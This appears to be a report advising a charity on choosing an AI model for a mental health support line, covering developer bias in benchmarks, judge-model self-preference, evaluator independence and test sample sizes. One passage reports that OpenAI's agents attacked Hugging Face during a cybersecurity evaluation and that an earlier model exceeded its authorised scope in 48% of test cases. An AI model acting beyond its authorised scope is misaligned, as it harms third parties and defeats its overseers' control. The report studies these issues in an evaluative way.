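A developer that chooses which property to test also chooses what to count. For its separate tests with simulated users, OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* gives the results for long conversations about self-harm as roughly 99% for newer models and 86% for an earlier one, a big improvement. If 1% of replies break the policies, independently of each other, a conversation with 40 replies still has a 33% chance of containing at least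 one that does. OpenAI could instead have reported the share of conversations with at least one such reply, which the charity would probably have found more useful.

The choice of cases can also affect the results, as Stewart and colleagues' audit showed for the mix of items in HarmBench. OpenAI generated MentalHealthBench's conversations to represent general patterns of use, user profiles and writing styles, using techniques meant to protect privacy. Its researchers warn that the mix of topics doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT. It won't match the messages a support line gets either, so the charity would need the emergency scores separately. Astra could lead by 8 points on the other conversations, trail by 3 on emergencies and still lead by about 4.9 overall. Releasing the conversations is a safeguard because anyone can read them, count the topics and recalculate the results.

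Sometimes a developer's choice of test cases puts its own existing models at a disadvantage. OpenAI builds several of its in-house safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer tests both on the prompts that the old model failed, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on only 10%, although they are equally safe overall. A rival's model would get the same advantage as the new one. Such a test is useful for checking whether the developer has fixed a known fault, but it exaggerates progress.

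OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from a test that the company built after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test measures whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The result suggests that OpenAI fixed this particular problem, but there is reason for caution because the company designed the test in response to its own incident and the announcement compares Astra only with its predecessor.

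### The rubric and the length of replies

Clinicians set the weights in MentalHealthBench, which limits OpenAI's influence over what counts as a good reply. Having two people write the criteria independently is also better than asking one to approve a draft. But OpenAI recruited the clinicians and gave them the task, and a change in weights can reverse the ranking of two replies, as it did for the two models on the charity's scorecard.

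OpenAI acknowledges that HealthBench, like DistressBench, tends to reward long replies, and warns that developers can use them to raise scores artificially. It therefore adjusts its HealthBench scores. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses 2.99 points for every extra 500 characters, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate. The table shows the effect on two of its own models:

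| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before adjustment | 50.9 | 52.1 | +1.2 |
| Average reply, in characters | 1,922 | 1,514 | −408 |
| Score after adjustment | 51.4 | 55.0 | +3.6 |

Two thirds of the improvement that OpenAI reports on HealthBench therefore comes from the adjustment for length. The adjustment is reasonable, since shorter replies that cover as much are better for most people, and OpenAI publishes both sets of scores. However, OpenAI set the penalty by running its own models at different levels of wordiness, and extra length might earn another developer's model more or fewer points. A model that wrote 4,500 characters, roughly the length of Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply on DistressBench, would lose about 15 points, enough to put a good model near the bottom. A developer comparing its models with rivals' should publish scores with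 and without such an adjustment, along with the length of each model's replies.

### Settings, training and the decision to publish

A developer that tests a rival's model may lack the rival's knowledge of how to run it well. The evaluator chooses how long the model may reason, what system prompt it gets, and how to handle replies that a filter blocks. Claude Fable 5 lost about six points on DistressBench because of blank replies, which may have come from the way the model was accessed rather than from the model itself.

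An earlier OpenAI test, PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), shows how much settings can matter. It measures how well models can reproduce research papers. With a simple set-up, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. With a second set-up that stopped models from finishing early, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 16.1%. The researchers said that the second set-up's prompts seemed to suit OpenAI's models better, and they suspected that Claude would come first again with a different modification. OpenAI published both results, but it could have presented either model as the winner by reporting only one.

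For MentalHealthBench, OpenAI collected four replies from each model, which reduces the effect of luck but does not correct for a badly chosen setting. OpenAI could address this by asking Anthropic how to run Claude, or by letting Anthropic submit Claude's replies for scoring.

Training is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI had the conversations and criteria before anyone else, and the people who improve its models may work with the same clinicians, or with similar data, as those who write its tests. This can raise the score even if no one copies test items into the training data. A model trained on hundreds of similar conversations, scored against similar criteria, will do better on new ones of the same type. Some of that improvement is real learning that would also help users, and the rest is familiarity with what the criteria reward.

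Releasing the test openly lets outsiders look for signs that a model was trained on it, but only OpenAI can search OpenAI's training data. An independent group could write new conversations to the same specification and check whether Astra still leads. Keeping part of the test secret would help only if someone other than OpenAI held that part.

Finally, a developer can choose not to publish tests that its model loses. Suppose a developer's model and a rival's are equally good, and the developer builds five tests, each equally likely to put either model first. There is a 97% chance that at least one test puts the developer's own model first. If the developer publishes only the tests its model wins, readers will see it beat the rival every time, even though the two models are equally good.

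OpenAI has a decent record of publishing unfavorable results, including the August regression on self-harm. It has also begun to include MentalHealthBench in its regular safety reports, which makes it awkward to drop the test if a later model does badly. But regular reporting starts only after a test exists, so it doesn't address the selection of new tests. To address that, a developer would have to announce each comparison before running it and commit to publishing the result.

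### Whether judge models favour their relatives

Most of these influences are hard to measure, but researchers have studied that of the judge model in some detail. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the preferences of judge models and humans. GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Anthropic's Claude v1 gave its own about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure the effect was real.

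Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. When models compared summaries of news articles, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time. When models were trained to recognise their own summaries better, their preference for them grew in proportion. This is better evidence of bias than a preference alone, because the training changed the models' ability to recognise their summaries, not the quality of the summaries.

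GPT-5.6 Sol scored Astra's replies, not its own, but the two models come from the same developer and may have similar training data and similar criteria for a good reply. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges also favour models related to them, such as those trained on the judge's output or from the same family.

An evaluator that prefers its own work can be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and coding questions, whose answers can be checked. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better, but they still tended to prefer them when those answers were wrong. A mental health test has no answer key, so it is hard to tell an evaluator's good judgement from favouritism.

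GPT-5.6 Sol scores MentalHealthBench replies against specific criteria, which probably reduces the problem, since the models tested on DistressBench rarely favoured their own replies once they were given a criterion. Judging empathy is still more subjective than checking whether a reply names a crisis line.

For bias to explain the whole 4.9-point gap, GPT-5.6 Sol would have to score Astra's replies about 5 points out of 100 higher than equally good replies from Claude. FACTS Grounding (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google test of whether a model's answers stick to a document, averages the scores of three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers found that judges rated their own replies about 3% higher on average. A bias of that size could explain part of Astra's lead but not all of it, though the comparison is loose because the judges do different tasks in the two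 tests.

The closest evidence on mental health comes from *HealthBench-Psych*, by a hospital group in Boston. It used a language model to pick out HealthBench's mental health conversations, then had clinicians check the selection in two blinded rounds. Conversations already known not to belong were mixed in to test the clinicians' judgment. The result was 610 conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable*, which relied partly on OpenAI's own classification, identified 332 in the same data, so the count depends on who selects the conversations.

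They then tested 20 models with three judges from different companies, and the judges produced nearly identical rankings. The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau:

τ = 1 − 2*D* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of pairs of models and *D* is the number of pairs that two judges put in opposite orders. Twenty models make 190 pairs. The lowest value of τ was 0.92, so any two judges put at most about eight of them in opposite orders.

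This is good evidence that a judge's bias toward its own company's models doesn't determine the ranking as a whole. It is weaker evidence about first place, because the leading models were statistically tied and a few points of favouritism could easily reorder them without changing the other pairs. All three judges also applied criteria that OpenAI had collected to conversations that OpenAI had chosen, so replacing the judge removes only one possible source of influence. Anyone with access to the models could repeat the exercise on MentalHealthBench, and it would be the simplest way to find out whether Astra's lead depends on having GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

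### How often the maker wins

If developers' interests strongly affected their tests, their own models should usually come first. This can be checked in four well-known tests. OpenAI made GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests work tasks from 44 occupations, and SWE-Lancer (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses real freelance programming jobs. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) uses a simulated user to look for deception and other misconduct, and its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether models treat opposing political views even-handedly.

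| Test | Maker | First place | Main method of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI | OpenAI's o3 (60%), then xAI's Grok 3 (54%) | OpenAI judge model |
| MentalHealthBench | OpenAI | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57.3%) | OpenAI judge model |
| GDPval | OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (47.6%), ahead of GPT-5 (38.8%) | Human experts who didn't know which work came from which model |
| SWE-Lancer | OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software tests and real managers' past choices |
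| PaperBench | OpenAI | Anthropic's or OpenAI's model, depending on the set-up | OpenAI judge model |
| FACTS Grounding | Google | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Three judge models from different companies |
| *Petri* | Anthropic | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly tied with GPT-5 | Judge model |
| *Measuring political bias in Claude* | Anthropic | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) | Anthropic judge model |

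A model's GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which experts rated its work at least as good as a human professional's. OpenAI published the results even though Anthropic's model beat OpenAI's by almost nine points, so the company doesn't suppress every comparison it loses.

In the OpenAI rows, Anthropic's models came first on both tests that used no judge model, and OpenAI's came first on both health tests, which an OpenAI model scored. This suggests that a judge model may favor its own developer's models, but the tests also differ in subject and date, and PaperBench fits the pattern only half the time. Eight tests picked for being well known can't settle the question, particularly as nobody outside the companies knows how many comparisons they left unpublished.

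The tests that rivals won also provide little evidence about safety in mental health. GDPval and SWE-Lancer measure useful work, and a company may find it easier to admit that a competitor's model does such work better than that it is safer for suicidal people. Anthropic's political bias test is a partial counterexample because it measures conduct, and Anthropic still reported that two rivals scored slightly higher than its own best model.

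Outside studies support OpenAI's claims about its own progress. Digital Trends describes research from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce also found large improvements since that generation. DistressBench, from Scale AI, which has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, gives some support to the ranking of developers. OpenAI's best model there beat Anthropic's best by 4.8 points, although both companies' models were different from the ones in the MentalHealthBench comparison. SIM-VAIL and mPACT, which tested older models, had put Claude ahead on suicide risk or on concerning behaviour in general. Astra's lead is therefore believable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's models are better in every kind of crisis conversation.

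### When developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They switched off some of the usual external safeguards and published their findings in August. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini were aligned at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when the user and the deployer gave conflicting ones, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their training.

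Neither company declared itself the winner, which is mildly encouraging. But both had agreed to the exercise in advance and knew the other would publish too, so their results may be more generous to the competitor than those in an ordinary product launch. Anthropic warned that exact comparisons were hard to make fairly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

The result of OpenAI's test of factual accuracy can depend on whether one counts errors or correct answers, even when both sides agree on the data. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions and so made few errors. OpenAI's models answered far more, getting more right and more wrong. On this evidence, a hospital worried about false information would prefer Claude, while someone who needs an answer would prefer the OpenAI models.

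With the right design, an exchange like this could measure the advantage a developer gets from writing the test. Suppose developers X and Y each write a test of crisis conversations and run it on both models. X's model leads by 6 points on X's test and trails by 2 on Y's. If the real gap between the models is *g* and each developer gets the same home advantage *h*, then:

*g* + *h* = 6 and *g* − *h* = −2

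so *g* = 2 and *h* = 4. X's model is better, but by a third of what X's own test suggests. This works only if both tests measure the same property on the same scale. In 2025 the two companies tested mostly different behaviours, so their results can't give a value for *h*. Two companies that both wanted to show they were safe for vulnerable users could agree on a shared specification, write 500 conversations each, and publish all four results.

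### Sponsors and drug trials

Medicine has a much longer record of companies testing their products against competitors'. "Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine" (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs head to head. Of the 42 reports, 33 had a drug company as sponsor, and in 90% of those the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, which led to the contradictory findings in the title.

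The researchers pointed to choices about dose, which patients to admit, statistical methods and how to word the findings, all of which can favor a sponsor's drug without anyone faking data. A sponsor might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, which then seems not to work, or with too high a dose, which causes side effects. Running a competitor's language model with the wrong settings is very similar.

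A Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered a much wider range of drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable effectiveness results (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of industry-sponsored studies would. The effect is smaller than in the antipsychotic trials, partly because many of these studies compared a drug with a placebo or no treatment, and an effective drug should do better in those comparisons whoever funds the study.

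Ordinary quality checks didn't explain the difference. The industry studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Similarly, a language model benchmark can have expert authors, careful statistics and a clear paper, and still be biased towards the developer that made it.

The analogy with drug trials fails in several ways, some of them to the developers' credit. Repeating a drug trial takes years and a great deal of money, whereas a research group can rerun an open benchmark in days and change the judge or the weights. Developers also publish tests that rivals win, while the sponsors of the antipsychotic trials rarely published results that favored a rival's drug.

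Other differences make developer-made benchmarks less trustworthy than drug trials. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, deliberately or not, which a drug company can't do with a drug. MentalHealthBench uses a language model to grade another language model's replies, whereas even a biased trial measures what happens to patients. Drug companies generally have to register their trials before they start, so outsiders can notice when results are never published. Developers have no equivalent requirement for benchmark comparisons.

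Medical research also has strong customs about disclosure, and some makers of mental health tests now follow them. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk conversations, discloses that Kivira Health paid for the engineering of its platform and that some of its researchers work there. It also lists who led the clinical and technical work. As with Slingshot AI's study of its own app, disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, but it helps readers see which decisions to check.

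### The case for letting developers make the tests

Developers have good reasons to make their own tests. They can pay for expert work that few universities or charities could afford. More than 80 clinicians worked on MentalHealthBench, and 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on HealthBench. When OpenAI released HealthBench, it also made the fair criticism that many existing tests were unrealistic, had little validation by experts, or were already too easy for the best models.

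Developers also know how people use their products. An outside researcher can guess that users hint at suicide by asking for help with a letter, but OpenAI can look for such requests across a billion users and learn what its models get wrong. Tests that ignore this information will tend to cover only the dangers that researchers can imagine. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about mental health conversations, which shows that they can share what they know without writing the test themselves. This weakens the argument that only a developer can make a realistic test, but not the argument that developers have to be involved.

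A developer wants to beat its rivals on a test, but it also needs to learn where its own models fail. MentalHealthBench seems to serve the second purpose fairly well. OpenAI's best model scored only 57.3%, and its researchers report that models still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. A company that only wanted to advertise its models would have written an easier test. The reported weaknesses are more credible than the ranking, because OpenAI gains nothing by exaggerating its own models' faults.

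The best argument for developer-made tests is that developers can release them openly, which lets outsiders check them. OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and criteria, so some researchers were able to find that it includes few suicidal crises, and others were able to check its mental health results with three judges. If a firm keeps its test private to stop developers from training on it, outsiders can't check it this way, and buyers have to trust the firm about the quality of the items.

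MentalHealthBench's open release has let every developer study the test and train for it since 23 September 2026, and this problem grows with time. Scores for models released before then can reflect OpenAI's head start, since only OpenAI had the test, and scores for later models may reflect any developer's preparation for it. The charity could avoid both problems by asking clinicians who have never seen the test to write new criteria for a few of the charity's own typical messages, then scoring both models' replies without telling the scorers which model wrote each one.

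## Independent evaluators and an organisation's own tests

If the charity doesn't want to rely on a developer's test, it can look for evaluators that have no model of their own in the comparison. These evaluators still need money, and some need a developer's permission to do their work, so their independence is a matter of degree. The charity can also run its own tests, which will be much smaller than the published ones but can use the charity's own service and its users' language.

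### Who pays and who gives access

A buyer can ask who pays an evaluator, who gives it access to the models, who can see or delay its results, and what else it sells. The makers of the mental health tests described earlier have quite different interests:

| Evaluator | Main source of money | Interest in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Non-profit | Needs developers' cooperation for usage data and for special access to their apps |
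| mpathic | Investors, and work for leading developers | Tests its customers' models and sells help with the kinds of fault it finds |
| Spring Health, Sword Health | Sales of health services and technology | May gain if general chatbots look inadequate |
| Scale AI | Sales of data and evaluations | Meta, which owns 49%, had models in the test |
| Government institutes | Taxes | Sell no rival product, but need developers' permission to test unreleased models |

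Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a buyer can check what rights the developers had over the results. Most evaluators' contracts are harder to check. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, judged independence from outward signs because the contract terms weren't public.

Transluce depended on the developers for usage data and for its comparison of APIs with apps. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the usage data, and if they left out a kind of conversation, Transluce's simulated users may not have covered it either. Google DeepMind gave access but no usage data, so the simulated users may resemble ChatGPT or Claude users more closely than Gemini users. Transluce also offers Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents, and a buyer could ask whether any of the tested developers pay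 for it.

Mpathic has commercial reasons to judge models both leniently and harshly. GeekWire reported that it raised $15 million in 2025 and works with leading developers to prevent harmful behaviour. A terrible result could upset a customer, and a perfect one would leave mpathic with less to sell. Its conclusion that models are getting safer but are still not safe enough suits both interests. The conclusion may still be true, since DistressBench found similar weaknesses.

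Spring Health and Sword Health have no obvious reason to prefer one developer's chatbot to another's, so their rankings of general models may be more trustworthy than their judgements of how good those models are. Either company would have such a reason if it built its own product on one of the models it tested, so a buyer should check.

For Scale AI, the ranking is the bigger worry, because its part-owner's models came out on top.

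Government institutes avoid most of these commercial conflicts. In July 2026, the US institute NIST launched a programme that compares models on the same data and keeps that data out of their training sets. It will publish the results, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). But a government chooses which subjects its institutes test, and none of the multi-turn mental health tests described earlier came from a government institute. The charity may therefore have to choose between an independent test of another subject and a less independent test of multi-turn mental health conversations.

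### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1, which is dated 4 December 2025 according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum's founding members included RAND, a research institute, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

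AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The developer of the tested system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular ties, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. For many ties other than control by the developer, the standard requires only disclosure.

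Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist has large gaps. It asks about simultaneous employment but not about a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One co-author of Transluce's mental health report had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety report for GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce tested. The checklist's employment question wouldn't reveal this. GPT-4o did very badly in Transluce's evaluation, so there is little sign that this connection helped OpenAI, but readers should be able to judge that for themselves.

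In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, someone on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The question was too narrow to cover this conflict, but METR told readers about it anyway, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. A revised checklist could ask about recent and prospective jobs.

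The rule on control applies to the developer under test, but not expressly to that developer's competitors. This gap matters more for rankings, where every developer competes with the others, and it makes the rule too weak for that use. For example, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company Anthropic had invested in in April 2025, would be one of its outside assessors. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't prohibit the arrangement.

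Donors and staff may also influence evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long funded work on AI risk. Some of the members' staff used to work for developers. It is hard to say which way these ties would bias a result. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe might welcome alarming findings, while one who owns shares in a developer might not.

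AEF-1 is still useful to a buyer because a completed checklist makes evaluators easier to compare, and a refusal to complete one is informative. But the charity should add its own questions about past work, job offers, and ties to any company in the ranking.

### Staying on good terms with developers

Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers may need their goodwill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often have to share a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out large tests.

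This complaint applies mainly to unreleased models. Anyone, including the charity, can pay to use a released model through its API, so an evaluator can usually publish a harsh result without asking permission. The pressure returns if the evaluator wants extra access, as Transluce did when it compared APIs with apps. An evaluator that hopes to get the same access again has a reason to be gentle, even if its contract gives the developer no say over the results. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this incentive.

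Developers generally treat outside testing as optional. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, recommends it "where appropriate" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) and so leaves the decision to the developer.

Changing who pays could remove some of the pressure on evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers contribute to a common fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. But the fund would still depend on developers as a group, so evaluators might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed all developers. AILuminate's governance has a similar problem.

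### The audit laws and pledges of 2026

In September 2026, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that a group of experts would advise in November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the bills, warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they test can create a conflict of interest.

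The other main changes are voluntary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive quickly endorsed the idea. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines as unsettled.

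CNBC also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators inside a company learn less if the staff are afraid to talk to them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets stricter conditions than AEF-1. It asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with leading developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Mpathic would probably fail the first condition. The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, funding that would continue after an unflattering result, and publication of findings with only limited and temporary redactions. The letter can't compel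 companies to accept these conditions, but if they accepted all of them, evaluators would have much less reason to try to please the companies.

Most laws elsewhere rely on developers to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some overlap. The strictest duties often came from related fields. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank requires licensed financial institutions to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A health regulator could impose a similar duty on organisations that run support lines.

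For now, these changes will help the charity only a little. California's registry might make it easier to find an auditor, but embedded evaluators will mostly study the developer's models and practices, not a text service that someone else built with those models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a supplier could use a narrow audit to deflect blame after its product had harmed someone.

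### Secret questions and public methods

An independent evaluator also has to decide how much of its test to publish. Publishing everything, as OpenAI did with MentalHealthBench, helps outsiders check the test but lets developers train for it.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking answers and combining the marks. The design is the property the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American university admissions test, works roughly this way. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

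Evaluators have strong reasons to keep their test questions and weightings secret. Truong and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming website and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions. They also review economic models in which an evaluator gains by hiding how it will weight the results. A developer that doesn't know whether results on suicide or on eating disorders will count for more has a reason to improve its model on both.

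Evaluators who keep their questions secret still have to send them to the developer to test a model through an API. The developer may store the questions and could later train on them. Writing new questions for each round helps, but it makes results from different rounds harder to compare.

Keeping content private would have prevented much of the outside checking of HELM Safety and HealthBench. Truong and colleagues' definition of content includes the method of combining marks, so that method would be hidden. Yet they also want evaluators to explain how they derive scores, so it's not very clear what they would keep private. It would be better to publish the rubric, the weights and a random sample of the questions, and to let an outside group inspect the rest in confidence.

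Trust in a private test also depends on who runs it. Truong and colleagues note that a company that writes private tests and also sells consulting might shape a test to suit its clients. They rate trust in NIST's face recognition tests as high but trust in Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards as only moderate, partly because of this kind of concern, although both organisations keep their test data secret.

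Evaluators also keep some material secret to prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute summarises advice from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as data about weapons or ways round a model's safeguards. Most conversations about distress don't pose this risk, so the main reason to keep mental health tests secret is to stop developers from training on the questions.

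### Testing the finished service

The charity can keep the content of its own test private at no extra cost, provided it doesn't publish its conversations and its contract stops the supplier from training on them. More importantly, it can test the product that people will use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, copy its real working conditions, and ask which risks the safeguards don't address and what new ones would appear if the safeguards failed.

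Suppose the charity has installed a filter that, as a precaution, blocks any reply containing the word "suicide". The filter would stop the model from asking directly whether someone was thinking about suicide, which was worth four of the ten points in the fictional rubric. Model A and Model B would both become worse at the charity's most important task, and no published test of the models without the filter could reveal it. The charity would find the problem within its first few test conversations.

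The test messages should look like those the charity receives. Its users may misspell words, switch between English and Polish, or use local slang for drugs. They may send three short texts before the model answers the first. Volunteers can write new messages in this style, or adapt real ones if the charity has a lawful basis for doing so and removes identifying details.

The charity should use its records to decide how long the test conversations last. If half its real conversations end within 20 messages but one in 20 goes past 100, a test of ten-message conversations would not cover the longer ones. Long conversations cost more to run and take longer to read, but the charity could test extra ones and report those results separately.

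The charity's own specialists should then judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Clinicians often disagree, as the SIM-VAIL and MindEval studies found, so two people should read each conversation and discuss the ones they score differently. The charity should also write down what its test leaves out. Yu and colleagues recommend this for every benchmark, but found it in only about a third of the 210 they reviewed.

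In-house testers can have a conflict of interest too. A manager who has spent a year arguing for the new service will want it to pass, and a company that sells its service has an even stronger motive. October Health's *Mental Health Concern Recognition* reports how the company's chatbot Luna handled 100 invented cases. Luna passed all of them, with an average score of 7.99 out of 8. The chatbot uses one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and another version was the main judge, so the two may miss the same problems.

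October Health is open about several limits of the test. It also tested a second chatbot, Ivy, which gives diet advice, but excluded it from the score after the evaluation because it has a different role. Ivy's results are still available to download. In an earlier edition, October Health reported that Luna passed 99 of 100 cases and Ivy passed 96. Excluding a diet chatbot is reasonable, but doing so after the test raises the suspicion that the results influenced the decision. The charity should decide beforehand which conversations count, what a failure is, and how many failures would make it reject a model.

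### What 300 conversations without a failure can show

Suppose Model B, with the charity's instructions and filter, completes 300 test conversations without a serious failure. A model with a small failure rate could easily produce this result by chance.

If the chance of failure in each conversation is *p*, and the conversations are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, using the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

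(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 conversations, *p* is about 1%. If the service grows to 50,000 conversations a month, the result is compatible with anything from no failures to about 500 a month:

| Test conversations, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 50,000 conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
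| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The charity needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. If it finds one failure, it needs about 47,000 conversations in total to rule it out. October Health's 100 passes are in the top row. The improvement from 99 passes to 100 could easily be chance.

The test conversations also have to resemble the real ones they represent. If all 300 tests are about suicide, the 1% limit applies only to real conversations about suicide. If those make up 30% of the total, or 15,000 a month, the limit is 150 failures a month among them, and the tests provide no direct evidence about the other 35,000 conversations.

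Repeating scenarios raises the limit. If 60 scenarios were run five times each, with results as similar as in the earlier example, the 300 conversations would provide about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.8%.

Reading the conversations takes the most time. At five minutes each, 300 conversations take 25 hours, which a few supervisors could manage in a week. Reading 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work for one person.

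A judge model could do most of the reading. Suppose it catches 80% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. To allow for the failures it misses, the charity would need 37,500 conversations instead of 30,000. Its staff would spend roughly 31 hours reading the 375 or so that were flagged. The charity would also have to check how good the judge is, which it could do by inserting, say, 100 bad replies written by its own specialists into test conversations and counting how many the judge flags.

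Even a test of 300 conversations is useful for finding common faults. If the true failure rate is 2%, the charity has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a single reply that encourages suicide may be enough to reject a model. But finding no failures in a test this small is very weak evidence that a model has no rare faults.

### A limited pilot

Real users behave in ways that tests with volunteers and simulated users miss, so the next step is a small pilot. In the safest version, the model drafts each reply and a volunteer decides whether to send it to the person in distress, much as human coaches do in the school app Sonar. The volunteers' corrections also show the charity where the model goes wrong.

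The charity wants a model because few volunteers work at night, but that shortage also makes the pilot easiest to run during the day. People who write at three in the morning may be more isolated, more tired or more often drunk, so even a very successful daytime pilot might not show how the model would do at night. The charity could pay staff to supervise a few nights before it lets the model reply alone.

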